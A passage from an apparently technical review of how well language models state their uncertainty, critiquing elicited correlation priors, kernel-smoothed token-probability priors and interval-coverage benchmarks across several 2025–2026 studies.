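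The explanation's central claim, about missing context, is its weakest. If every stated standard deviation had been 0.1, an average log penalty of 4.10 would imply a mean squared error of about 0.11. Sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.1 accounts for only 0.01 of this. The other 0.10 combines differences between contexts with mistakes about variables that the prompt described well.

Separating the two would require asking about the same pair of variables with more and less context. Gong and Castro Fernandez compared ordinary descriptions with meaningless names and tried nothing in between. They used altitude and rainfall as an illustration and did not test GPT-4o with and without the country. Their experiment is strong evidence that the stated width was nearly constant and far too small, but it does not show how much of the shortfall came from missing context.

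### A prior built from token probabilities

The paper's alternative, the Logit-based Calibrated Prior, prompts the model for only the correlation, not a standard deviation. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities.) The software then lists the possible numeric answers with their token probabilities and divides each probability by the total so that they add up to 1.

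The result is a set of spikes at values such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with nothing in between. To turn them into a continuous curve, the method places a small Gaussian, known as a kernel, on each value and adds the kernels together:

p(r) = Σ pⱼ × (Gaussian density at r with mean rⱼ and standard deviation h)

Here pⱼ is the probability of the answer rⱼ, and h is the kernel width. Gong and Castro Fernandez first tried untuned kernels, whose widths had a median of 0.08. For the final version, they tuned h on 300 held-out pairs and used the resulting width, 0.4, for every question.

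| Prior | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average information content (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with stated mean and standard deviation | 49.1% | 4.10 |
| Token probabilities, untuned kernels | 59.9% | 1.73 |
| Token probabilities, kernel width of 0.4 | 89.2% | 0.27 |
| Flat from −1 to 1 | 92.3% | 0.69 |

Only the tuned prior beats the flat prior on information content. On average, it assigns the true correlation about one and a half times the density that the flat prior does. Its coverage is six percentage points short of 95% and slightly below the flat prior's.

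### How much of the gain comes from widening

The important change between the second and third rows of the table is that the kernels became about five times as wide. The tuned width is the same for every question, and the earlier width was 0.1 for almost every question. The token probabilities may therefore contribute little, and almost any sufficiently wide prior might have been enough.

A rough calculation supports this. If GPT-4o's stated means stayed the same and every standard deviation were 0.33, the square root of the mean squared error of 0.11, the average penalty would be log(0.33√(2π)) + ½, or 0.31. This is close to the tuned prior's 0.27. The estimate ignores the cut-off at ±1 and assumes that all the stated standard deviations were 0.1. If the quarter that were not 0.1 had all been 0.2, the penalty would be about 0.4. Even then, widening alone would produce more than nine tenths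 of the improvement from 4.10 to 0.27. The baselines do not include the obvious comparison, a Gaussian with one width tuned on the same 300 pairs.

The token probabilities carry some information of their own. The untuned kernels are slightly narrower than the typical stated standard deviation, with a median of 0.08 compared with 0.10. Yet their coverage is 11 points higher and their penalty is less than half as large, so the spread of possible answers must be adding width. It may also put a little probability on distant values, enough to avoid the worst penalties.

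Kernels with a width of 0.4 hide most of this. In the earlier example, the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to correlations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The variance of these answers is 0.0049, and smoothing adds 0.4², or 0.16. The standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.41, and 97% of the variance comes from the smoothing. If the model instead split its probability evenly between 0.65 and −0.1, as it might if it were allowing for very different countries, the smoothed standard deviation would be 0.55. The method can therefore give a wider distribution for a vague question if the token probabilities spread out, but the standard deviation can't fall below 0.4, even for a precise question where the country is known and the correct value is 0.1.

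Cutting the kernel off at ±1 narrows it by an amount that depends on the size of the predicted correlation. The standard deviation is then 0.32 for a kernel centred on 0.6 and 0.24 for one centred on 1, because the cutoff removes half of it. This variation is unrelated to context and would occur even if every question were equally well specified.

Using the same width for almost every question also makes the prior fit some correlations better than others. Gong and Castro Fernandez found that it gave the highest density to strong positive correlations and the lowest to moderately negative ones, around −0.5. With the cut-off, a kernel centred on 0.6 has a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.97, which excludes those negative correlations. They also found that GPT-4o overestimates strong negative correlations and underestimates strong positive ones, which they attribute to conservative predictions.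 Any imperfect predictor shows some of this pattern when cases are sorted by their true values.

Other researchers have explicitly chosen a constant standard deviation. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to supply starting guesses about a new user's preferences, but fixes the standard deviation at 1 rather than taking it from the model. As one alternative, it tried eliciting eight answers per user, with different phrasings, temperatures and random seeds, and using their spread as the standard deviation. The spread was far smaller than the real uncertainty about the user because it mostly reflected randomness in how the model generates text.

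### The test of normality

Gong and Castro Fernandez justify their use of kernels by testing whether the distributions over numeric answers are Gaussian. For each question they fitted a Gaussian to the distribution, then applied a chi-square test, which compares observed with expected counts. The test rejected the Gaussian for 2,095 of the 2,096 pairs.

The test requires counts, but GPT-4o's token probabilities aren't counts, so the researchers multiplied them by 1,000, as though the model had answered each question a thousand times. The test statistic is proportional to this arbitrary multiplier. In the example with three possible answers, the fitted Gaussian implies probabilities of 0.17, 0.58 and 0.25 for 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, compared with the actual 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With a multiplier of 1,000, the statistic is 23.7, well above the usual threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. With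 a multiplier of 100, it is 2.4, and the same distribution passes the test.

The coarse grid of answers makes rejection even more likely. Models favour round numbers, and a smooth curve is a poor fit for a distribution with extra weight on them. Zou and Liu found the same habit in later models, where 98% of the elicited means were multiples of 0.05. The fitted Gaussian also assigns almost no probability to answers far from the centre, so the statistic becomes enormous if the model gives them even a trace of probability.

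The coverage of 49.1% has little to do with the shape of the distributions, which may well not be Gaussian. A Gaussian with the right variance would avoid most of the penalty whatever the true shape, and the untuned kernels, which impose no overall shape, still covered only 59.9%. The tuned kernels were meant to avoid a Gaussian shape but often reproduce it. Smoothing the three answers with a width of 0.4 produces a curve that, before any cut-off, is almost indistinguishable from a single Gaussian.

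### Contexts that reverse the correlation

Another experiment tested whether GPT-4o uses the context it receives or only repeats correlations from its training data. Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 pairs for which the model had predicted the right sign. They had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generate a setting for each pair in which the relationship would plausibly reverse, and they checked all 84 settings by hand. In one setting, cars have unstable experimental engines, and drivers of the more powerful ones accelerate gently for fear of an explosion. The researchers used the original correlation with its sign flipped as the correct answer.

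The prior got the new sign right in 80 of the 84 cases. Its average error was 0.30, its information content 0.25, and its coverage 92.9%. At least two of the four failures were reasoning errors. In the dangerous engines case, GPT-4o correctly explained that powerful cars would take longer to reach 100 km/h, but then predicted a negative correlation between horsepower and acceleration time.

This is good evidence that the centre of the prior moves with the context, because a model that merely recited memorised correlations would have failed almost every case. The experiment is much less informative about the width. Coverage was measured against invented values, such as an imaginary engine turning a correlation of −0.7 into exactly 0.7, and a wide interval on the correct side of zero will usually contain them. The experiment also doesn't test how GPT-4o handles missing context. The prompt supplied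 the fact it had to use, whereas in the rainfall question it would have to notice that a fact was absent.

### Ranking correlations from Chicago

The prior was meant to pick out surprising correlations, and the researchers tested it on the Chicago data. They mixed 15 correlations that experts had flagged as worth investigating with 100 drawn at random, then ranked all 115 from lowest to highest density under the tuned prior. Experts had flagged eight of the top ten. The flagged correlations had an average rank of 21.5, compared with 58 for a random order. Their average rank was 30.9 with RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model that the researchers had trained on a fifth of the benchmark. Ranking by the strength of the correlation did worst, with an average of 95.4, because the strongest correlations are often trivial, such as those between the same attribute in two different years.

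This success depends far more on the guesses than on the width. If every prior is a Gaussian of the same width, a low density means that the observed correlation is far from the guess. Widths of 0.1 and 0.4 would then produce the same order, apart from the effects of the cut-off and the spread in the token probabilities. The width would matter for setting a threshold of surprise or for combining the prior with data.

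### Later models

Several studies of newer models bear on whether the default of 0.1 was peculiar to GPT-4o, although none of them repeats the correlation prompt.

Some models still report nearly constant confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on recognising a teenager's writing and recorded their stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's confidence varied so little that it carried almost no information about individual answers. Average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 between models, so the score was more useful for identifying the model than for judging whether its answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5's confidence had a statistically significant positive correlation with correctness, and it was weak (0.12). However, confidence in a choice differs from a standard deviation, and a model might handle one better than the other.

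A closer parallel is *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), in which models predicted measured properties of molecules and stated a standard deviation for each. A typical set of 150 molecules had 30 distinct standard deviations, which is coarse but clearly not constant. This count may overstate the variety in the models' answers a little, because the study averaged three calls per molecule. A model that used only five different values could produce up to 35 different averages.

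Kabus and colleagues asked for correlations between clinical measurements, such as lung function, and exposure to air pollution. They put each question to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 50 times without requesting a standard deviation. The answers to a single question typically had a standard deviation of between 0.1 and 0.3, so the spread of the guesses alone was often larger than the standard deviation GPT-4o usually stated. For fine-particle pollution and total lung capacity, the answers formed two clusters, one positive and one negative, which a single mean and standard deviation would have hidden. When the prompt specified a patient population, such as long-term smokers or people from a rural obesity clinic, the answers overlapped heavily with those for other populations. Even the centre of the answers changed only slightly with context, whereas in GPT-4o's imaginary worlds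 the prompt more or less determined the direction of the change.

The standard deviation a model gives can change a lot when the prompt describes how much is known. *LLM-Prior* (2025) asked a model for beta distributions over the probability that a coin lands heads. When told that there was no information, the model returned the flat Beta(1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.29. For someone "quite confident" that the coin was fair, it gave Beta(5, 5), with a standard deviation of 0.15, and for someone very certain of a strong bias, it gave Beta(18, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.07. However, turning a stated degree of confidence into a number is much easier than noticing missing information that the prompt doesn't mention, and the flat prior for a coin is a standard textbook example.

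Zou and Liu ran the closest thing to a repeat of the random-name probe. They asked for priors on regression coefficients after replacing the variables' names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and their descriptions with an uninformative phrase. Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near zero, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. These standard deviations are three to ten times GPT-4o's 0.1. The scales are comparable because the variables are standardised, and the coefficient in a regression with one such variable equals the correlation.

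The newer models may be better at this, or the prompt may have made it easier because it stated that the variables were anonymous. Claude also still gave the same default answer on every draw, though a much safer one. A model that gives a wide interval when all the context is missing may still give one that is too narrow when only part of it is missing. When Zou and Liu restored the real names, Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients in a diabetes dataset but only four of ten in a breast cancer dataset.

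## Benchmarks: how often stated intervals contain the truth

Intervals from the Gaussian prior in the correlation experiment contained 49.1% of the true values, but that result comes from one model and one kind of question. Other researchers have measured coverage for quantities from body weight to the silver market. Coverage in their studies ranged from 9%, for intervals that should have reached 95%, to almost exactly the stated level.

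### Population statistics from memory

Renda and colleagues presented the OpenEstimate benchmark at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted quantities that a model could estimate from general knowledge but was unlikely to have read, so they calculated 178 averages, mostly for randomly chosen subgroups. Of the averages, 74 come from NHANES, a US health survey; 61 from PitchBook, a company finance database; and 43 from job advertisements on Glassdoor. For example, one question is about the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a stated range.

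The six models tested were all from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o and o4-mini. Most were no more accurate than the average of five randomly drawn people, companies or advertisements. This comparison also shows how wide the priors should be. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five adults has a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 kg. A model that is no more accurate than this should state a standard deviation of at least 9 kg.

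How well the models were calibrated depended on the subject. If a Gaussian prior is well calibrated, 80% of the true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean. On PitchBook, the interval had to extend three standard deviations from the mean to contain 80% of them, even for the best models. With essentially the same prompt, these models were also overconfident on NHANES, though less so, and underconfident on Glassdoor salaries.

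The CRPS, for which lower is better, gives nearly the opposite impression. o4-mini's score was 2.4 times that of the five-observation estimate on Glassdoor, where the stated widths were more than wide enough, and equal to it on PitchBook, where they were much too small. This is probably because the five-observation estimate is harder to beat on Glassdoor. Salaries within a group of jobs vary fairly little, so five advertisements give a good average, whereas one heavily funded company on PitchBook can badly distort an average of five.

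Even the overconfident priors were useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues used the same small samples to compare estimates based on o4-mini's prior with estimates based on a flat prior. With five observations, o4-mini's prior gave the more accurate estimate about 70% of the time in all three domains. With 30 observations, it did so 82% of the time on PitchBook but only 50% on NHANES. These percentages don't account for the size of the errors, so a narrow prior could have made a few estimates much worse with little effect on the percentages.

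The researchers also varied the answer format, asking for the distribution's parameters, a mean and standard deviation, or five quantiles. They tried different system prompts (standing instructions that precede a question), temperatures and levels of reasoning effort. None of these changes made much difference to GPT-4o or o4-mini.

Hobor and colleagues found far worse coverage with similar questions and newer models. They asked eleven models 400 questions, 100 each from NHANES, Glassdoor, a collection of international health statistics and a personality survey. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%.

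The models' best guesses were often far off. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Opus 4.5 and about 90% for Haiku 4.5. A model that guesses 4% when the truth is 40% has an error of 90%, and its interval would have to extend 36 percentage points above the guess to contain the truth. On NHANES percentages, the models' median prediction was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. But Renda and colleagues found that models guessed too high in all three domains, so the direction of the error seems to depend on how researchers choose the questions.

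Hobor and colleagues conclude that models default to low percentages when they are unsure about health. They also note that the models beat a constant guess of 50% on 97.5% of the questions about rare conditions but on only 57.8% of those about common ones. That comparison supports the conclusion only weakly, and less well than the gap between the medians does, because a guess of 50% is bound to be far off for rare conditions and closer for many common ones.

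### Forecasts with access to news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models need less guesswork when they can look things up. Eleven models gave 90% intervals for 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025, and the answers came from reports published between September 2025 and January 2026.

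No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when the answer exceeded 100,000.

Some of these questions were hardly forecasts. One was how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 in the Air India crash at Ahmedabad. The crash happened in June 2025, so articles from that summer could largely settle the answer. Such questions raise coverage without showing that a model can judge its own uncertainty. They may also help explain why coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it used five, though the same pattern would appear if models searched more on harder questions.

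Web search does not always help. Hobor and colleagues gave four models web access for a small subset of their questions, and answers with search were more accurate than answers without it only 39.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled with search. In the forecasting benchmark, however, background text and search generally improved coverage, especially for the weaker open-weight models. A news article may contain the exact number needed to answer a forecasting question, while a web page about American health is unlikely to contain the average for an unusual subgroup.

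Qin and Andriushchenko also tested GPT-5.4 without stating a confidence level, and its intervals covered 68% of the answers instead of 75%. When they asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models widened their intervals each time, but by too little, so the shortfall in coverage grew with the level.

The models adapted to difficulty to some extent, as their relative widths were larger where their relative errors were larger. Part of that relationship could be arithmetic, because the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value, and a small true value makes both ratios large.

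### Orders of magnitude and the perception tunnel

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that coverage depended even less on the requested level. Their benchmark, FermiEval, consists of questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers need only the right power of ten. They tested small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 questions. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage was 63% at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

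To explain the plateau, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has access to only part of its own belief at a time, as if through a tunnel. Let F be the cumulative distribution that the model has inferred from all the information it has. Each time it answers, the model uses only a slice of F containing a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The slice begins at a random position I, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − β.

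If the requested level is 1 − α, the model reports the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the slice as its lower bound L and upper bound U. In terms of the full distribution, these lie at

F(L) = I + βα/2

F(U) = I + β(1 − α/2)

Subtracting gives the probability between the bounds:

F(U) − F(L) = β(1 − α)

If F itself is well calibrated, this is also the expected coverage. It can never exceed β, however high the requested level. (The paper's appendix prints the difference as (1 − α)/β, which would exceed 1 at high levels and must be a slip.)

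With β = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, compared with GPT-4o-mini's actual 63%, 59% and 64%. A constant 62% fits slightly better. Each observed figure has a standard error of about two percentage points if it comes from all 500 questions, so the data are compatible with a tunnel but do not particularly support it.

A simpler possible explanation for a flat line is that the models had to give their bounds as whole powers of ten. If a Gaussian belief has a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the 90% interval should extend 0.82 powers of ten on either side and the 99% interval 1.29, but both round to 1. Rounding could therefore make a model's intervals the same width at both confidence levels, even if the unrounded intervals would differ.

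Mistakes in the answer key would also flatten the line, because widening an interval a little doesn't help if the listed answer is wrong. The Pennsylvania question seems to be an example. The state covers about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which gives roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies, but the answer in the key is 10¹³. A model that calculated correctly and stated a narrow interval around its result would count as overconfident.

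Many of the misses were also large. The benchmark's main measure is the interval score, a proper scoring rule that adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the truth to the nearest bound

The distance is zero if the truth lies inside the interval. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval. GPT-4o-mini scored 27.9 and 237.6 at these levels. If the widths and misses were about the same at both levels, the average distance was (237.6 − 27.9)/180, or about 1.2 powers of ten. Only a little over a third of the questions were misses, so the average miss was about three powers of ten. A few enormous errors could dominate this average, but it suggests that many intervals were far from the truth.

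The tunnel hypothesis makes the sharper prediction that the bounds should move when the same question is asked repeatedly, since the slice moves. For a Gaussian belief with β = 0.65 and a requested level of 95% (α = 0.05), the lower bound could fall anywhere from 2.1 to 0.3 standard deviations below the mean. Epstein and colleagues prove that the full distribution would then be recoverable. F(L), the belief's cumulative probability at the stated lower bound L, is uniform over a range of length 1 − β that starts at βα/2. Its α/2 quantile is therefore βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β), which equals α/2. As more lower bounds are collected, their α/2 quantile would converge on the correct lower bound, whatever the value of β. Epstein and colleagues did not test whether the bounds move this way, so the tunnel remains an assumption that would produce a plateau if true.

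### More reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which Epstein and colleagues suggest could make overconfidence worse. On average, fixing one chain can only reduce the entropy of the answer, compared with averaging over all the chains the model might have produced. A model that states an interval after following one chain may ignore the others.

The evidence on stated intervals does not fit this well. Hobor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort widened the intervals relative to the best guess but did not significantly change coverage or accuracy when they pooled the models. The two models they tested without a reasoning stage were about as overconfident as the rest.

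Qin and Andriushchenko obtained a more favourable result when they supplied background text:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Even with all 1,000 questions, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so GPT-5.1's changes could be noise. Opus 4.5's improvement is too large to be noise. Hobor and colleagues tested the same model without background text, and its accuracy barely changed with reasoning effort. Extra reasoning may help mainly when the model has material to reason about, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

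### Results for newer models

Newer releases have superseded all the models in these four benchmarks, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested later models, with conflicting results on whether the problem persists.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the most encouraging benchmark results. Six models read the registered plans of economics studies, most of which were randomised trials, and predicted results that first became public after the models' knowledge cut-off dates. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they contained only 65.3%. Intervals also tended to be wider where errors were larger, so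 the widths carried information about individual questions.

Several features of this study favour good calibration. The plans describe the population, the treatment and the outcome in detail. The prompt tells the model to include both uncertainty about the effect and sampling error, which is correct because the target is a published estimate. Most effects are also small. With effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, always predicting zero would have given a mean squared error of 0.040 on the questions for GPT-6 Astra, compared with the model's 0.021. The coverage figures are imprecise because there are only 36 papers, and Vivalt could reject the hypothesis that coverage was the intended 80% only for GPT-5.1.

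Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, found severe overconfidence in some of the same models. They generated artificial datasets with known causal effects, wrote a story about how the variables influence one another, and had twelve models analyse the data with code. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time overall and 46% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. The models had seen data, so these intervals are not elicited priors, but they show how newer models express uncertainty when they can calculate it.

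In 72% of the misses, the estimate was within 25% of the true effect, but the interval was too narrow to include it. In another 27%, the estimate was off by more than 25%. This split depends on the choice of 25% as the cutoff, because whenever an interval misses, its centre is off by more than half the interval's width. Still, a typical interval in the larger group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect.

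Coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% when the tables contained only poor measurements of important variables. Leban and colleagues examined the code from failed analyses by eight leading models. Nearly all of it used standard formulas or resampling to calculate the interval. These methods mostly capture sampling error and can leave out uncertainty about how to reconstruct a badly measured variable. The interval then omits part of the total variance, as it does when a prior leaves out differences between countries. But successful analyses used similar methods, so the choice of method alone does not explain the failures.

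Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how specified changes would affect machine learning systems. When the model had only a description of the experiment, its 80% intervals contained 51.4% of the outcomes. Adding a written explanation of why the change should work widened the intervals by 21%, but they contained 49.3% of the outcomes. The same model wrote the explanations, and fewer than half had usable content, so they may not have supplied any missing facts.

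### Why the figures differ

Coverage at different confidence levels is hard to compare directly, because the same fault causes a smaller shortfall at higher levels. If every interval is half as wide as it should be and the errors are Gaussian, coverage is 48% for 80% intervals, 59% for 90%, 67% for 95% and 80% for 99%. This makes the FermiEval plateau more striking, since 99% intervals should have contained the truth clearly more often than 90% intervals even if all of them were too narrow by the same factor.

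One can put the studies on a rough common scale by calculating how many times wider the intervals would have to be, assuming Gaussian errors centred on zero. A 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard deviations to either side. If it contains 74.6% of the true values, it actually extends 1.14, so it is too narrow by a factor of 1.645/1.14, or 1.4. Several models appear in more than one study, and the table shows four of them:

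| Model | Task | Stated level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Population statistics from memory (Hobor and colleagues) | 95% | 43% | 3.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | News forecasts with background text (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 65–73% | 1.5–1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | News forecasts with search (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 74% | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Trial results from study plans (Vivalt) | 80% | 75–83% | 0.9–1.1 times |
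| GPT-5.1 | News forecasts with search (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 75% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.1 | Trial results from study plans (Vivalt) | 80% | 65% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Trial results from study plans (Vivalt) | 80% | 75–83% | 0.9–1.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Causal effects from data (Leban and colleagues) | 95% | 46% | 3.2 times |

The calibration of three of the four models varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's intervals were about the right width in one study and too narrow by a factor of three in another, so much of the difference between benchmarks must come from the tasks and prompts. Saying that current models in general are well calibrated, or that they are overconfident, would be wrong for at least one of these studies.

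Qin and Andriushchenko found that, on the same task, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. Among the models Hobor and colleagues tested, size and general ability made much more difference than reasoning effort.

The source of the error also varies. In the causal analyses, most estimates were fairly close, but the intervals were too narrow. In the questions about American health, the guesses were often far too low, and correcting the width alone would have produced very wide intervals around poor guesses. Both faults appear on the common scale as intervals that are too narrow, so the factors only summarize how badly an interval fits its errors.

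### What coverage can show about the cause

In the study by Hobor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals were too narrow by a factor of 3.5, which means the stated variance was only about a twelfth of what it should have been. The missing variance could be between-context variance, ignorance about well-specified facts, or both, and coverage is the same in every case.

Some of the questions omit important context. One, about the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", doesn't specify the personality test or the score that counts as extreme. If scores are normally distributed, the answer is 16% if "extremely high" means more than one standard deviation above the average, and 2.3% if it means more than two. Even with every German's score, a model could not determine the answer without the researchers' threshold. Another question, about the percentage of Americans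 in 2017–2018 who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, makes the country, period and definition clear. Comparing coverage on these two kinds of question would be more informative than the overall figure.

The Conscientiousness question is also worded as a request for a "95% confidence interval", which the models could have taken to mean sampling error alone. For a survey of 500 people and a true percentage of 40%, sampling error is only about four percentage points on either side, which is far too narrow a margin for a guess from memory.

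Many models also flagged missing information. Apart from DeepSeek's empty replies at low effort, most of the responses that Hobor and colleagues counted as invalid were refusals or requests for clarification. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave invalid responses to about a quarter of the questions, and GPT-5-mini to between a fifth and a third. The researchers consider refusing or requesting clarification appropriate when a model is truly unsure. Coverage excludes these responses, so a model gets no credit for asking which threshold applies, and the remaining questions may be easier or better specified than the full set.

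A model's reply can also mention an ambiguity that its interval leaves out. Qin and Andriushchenko show GPT-5.1's reply to a question about Montreal's population in 2027. It predicted 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, and offered a separate estimate in case the user meant the city proper. The city has fewer than two million inhabitants, so the range excludes that reading. The reply is a good answer in conversation, but software that extracted only the numbers would get a narrow prior for a single context, without the caveat about the city proper.

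Missing context is not the only cause of overconfidence. In the causal analyses by Leban and colleagues, the models had the story, the data and the definitions, but their intervals still contained the truth less than half the time. The trial forecasts, by contrast, are consistent with detailed descriptions leading to good calibration. Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans, although the relationship varied between models. But those studies may simply be easier to predict.

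## Experiments that remove context or leave the question ambiguous

Researchers can test how much of a model's overconfidence comes from missing context by withholding information and checking whether the model's uncertainty grows. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, nearly all with short text answers. Text has no standard deviation, so most groups measured how much repeated answers to the same question differed.

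### Cutting the passage short

In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying passage. The experiment used 400 passages with one question each. The model received the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of its characters, or no passage. It answered each version ten times, in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7.

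Two measures summarise the ten answers. Agreement, which van Buuren calls confidence, is the share of answers that match the most common one. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. If five of the ten answers are identical, agreement is 0.5 whatever the other five are. Entropy is 0.69 if the other five also match one another and 1.50 if they all differ.

In a subset of 148 questions that depended on the passage, the model was always right when it had the full text. Without the text, accuracy fell to 0.05, but agreement fell only to 0.52, meaning the most common answer still came up about half the time even though it was nearly always wrong.

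Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely than agreement did, but partly because the subset was selected by entropy. A question qualified only if its entropy was at least 0.5 without the passage and at most 0.05 with it. This meant that all ten answers had to be identical with the passage, and agreement could not exceed 0.8 without it. In the full sample, which gives a fairer comparison, entropy explained 24% of the variance in accuracy with half the passage, and agreement explained 19%. Entropy is the better measure, but neither explains most of the variance.

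### Unanimous and wrong

Van Buuren sorts the questions by what happened when the passage was gone:

| Regime | Answers with the full passage | Answers without it | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | all correct | all correct | 54 (13.5%) |
| Biased | all correct | the same wrong answer each time | 41 (10.2%) |
| Uncertain | all correct | varied | 175 (43.8%) |
| Other | not always correct | any | 130 (32.5%) |

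One of the biased questions asks what AFC stands for. When given the passage, which is about American football, the model answers "American Football Conference". Without the passage, it answers "Asian Football Confederation", which is also a valid reading of the initials.

Entropy is zero and agreement is 1 in both the memorised and the biased regimes, so no measure computed from the samples can distinguish them. The unanimous answer was wrong for 41 of the 95 questions in these two regimes (43%). Van Buuren also proposes a "resolution ratio", the share of the no-passage entropy that the passage removes. The ratio is defined as zero when the no-passage entropy is zero, so for the AFC question it implies that the passage made no difference, even though the passage corrected the answer. Comparing the answers with and without the passage would reveal the problem, but this requires already having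 the passage.

More samples or a higher temperature might have moved some of the 41 questions into the uncertain regime. If a one-token alternative has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1, ten draws miss it 35% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, its probability falls to about 4%, and ten draws miss it 65% of the time. But if the model gives the alternative practically no probability, further sampling will not help.

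### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rule

Van Buuren judges these results by a standard from multiple imputation, a method for analysing data with gaps. The analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values drawn at random, analyses every completed dataset and pools the results. Let Q₁ to Qₘ be the estimates from m completed datasets, and let Ū be the average of their variances. The pooled estimate is the mean Q̄, and Rubin's rule gives its total variance:

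T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B, where B = Σ(Qₗ − Q̄)² / (m − 1)

Ū is the variance within the completed datasets, and B is the variance between them. The rule is the law of total variance estimated from a sample. The extra B/m accounts for the uncertainty in an average of only m draws.

Suppose a model answers the rainfall question five times, each time assuming some country, and gives correlations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.6. Each answer has a standard deviation of 0.1.

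- The mean is 0.5, and Ū is 0.01.
- The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.46, so B is 0.46/4, or 0.115.
- T is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.115, or 0.148, which gives a standard deviation of 0.38.

This standard deviation is close to the correct value of 0.37 for three equally likely countries. Not knowing the country accounts for 93% of the variance. If the model had assumed the United States all five times, B would be zero and the standard deviation would be 0.1. A model that picked among the three countries at random would pick the same one five times in a row about once in 81 attempts.

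Rubin's rule therefore works only if the imputation is what statisticians call "proper", meaning that the filled-in values vary as much as the missing information allows. Van Buuren's example is replacing every missing body mass index with an average value, which makes obesity look rarer than it is. The biased questions in the SQuAD experiment are the clearest cases of improper imputation. Van Buuren suggests that the cause may be the softmax, the function that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities, because it concentrates probability on the leading answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since a softmax gives equal probabilities whenever the scores are equal.

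The rule applies directly to numeric answers if each answer is the best estimate for one assumed context. A language model fills in the context and answers in a single step. Its answers may vary because the assumed country changes, because the correlation within a country is uncertain, or both. If both, B already includes some of the within-context variance, and adding Ū counts that part twice. Van Buuren did not test numeric answers, but the paper suggests scoring a child's development from a caregiver's incomplete report as a possible use.

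### Ambiguous questions and missing facts

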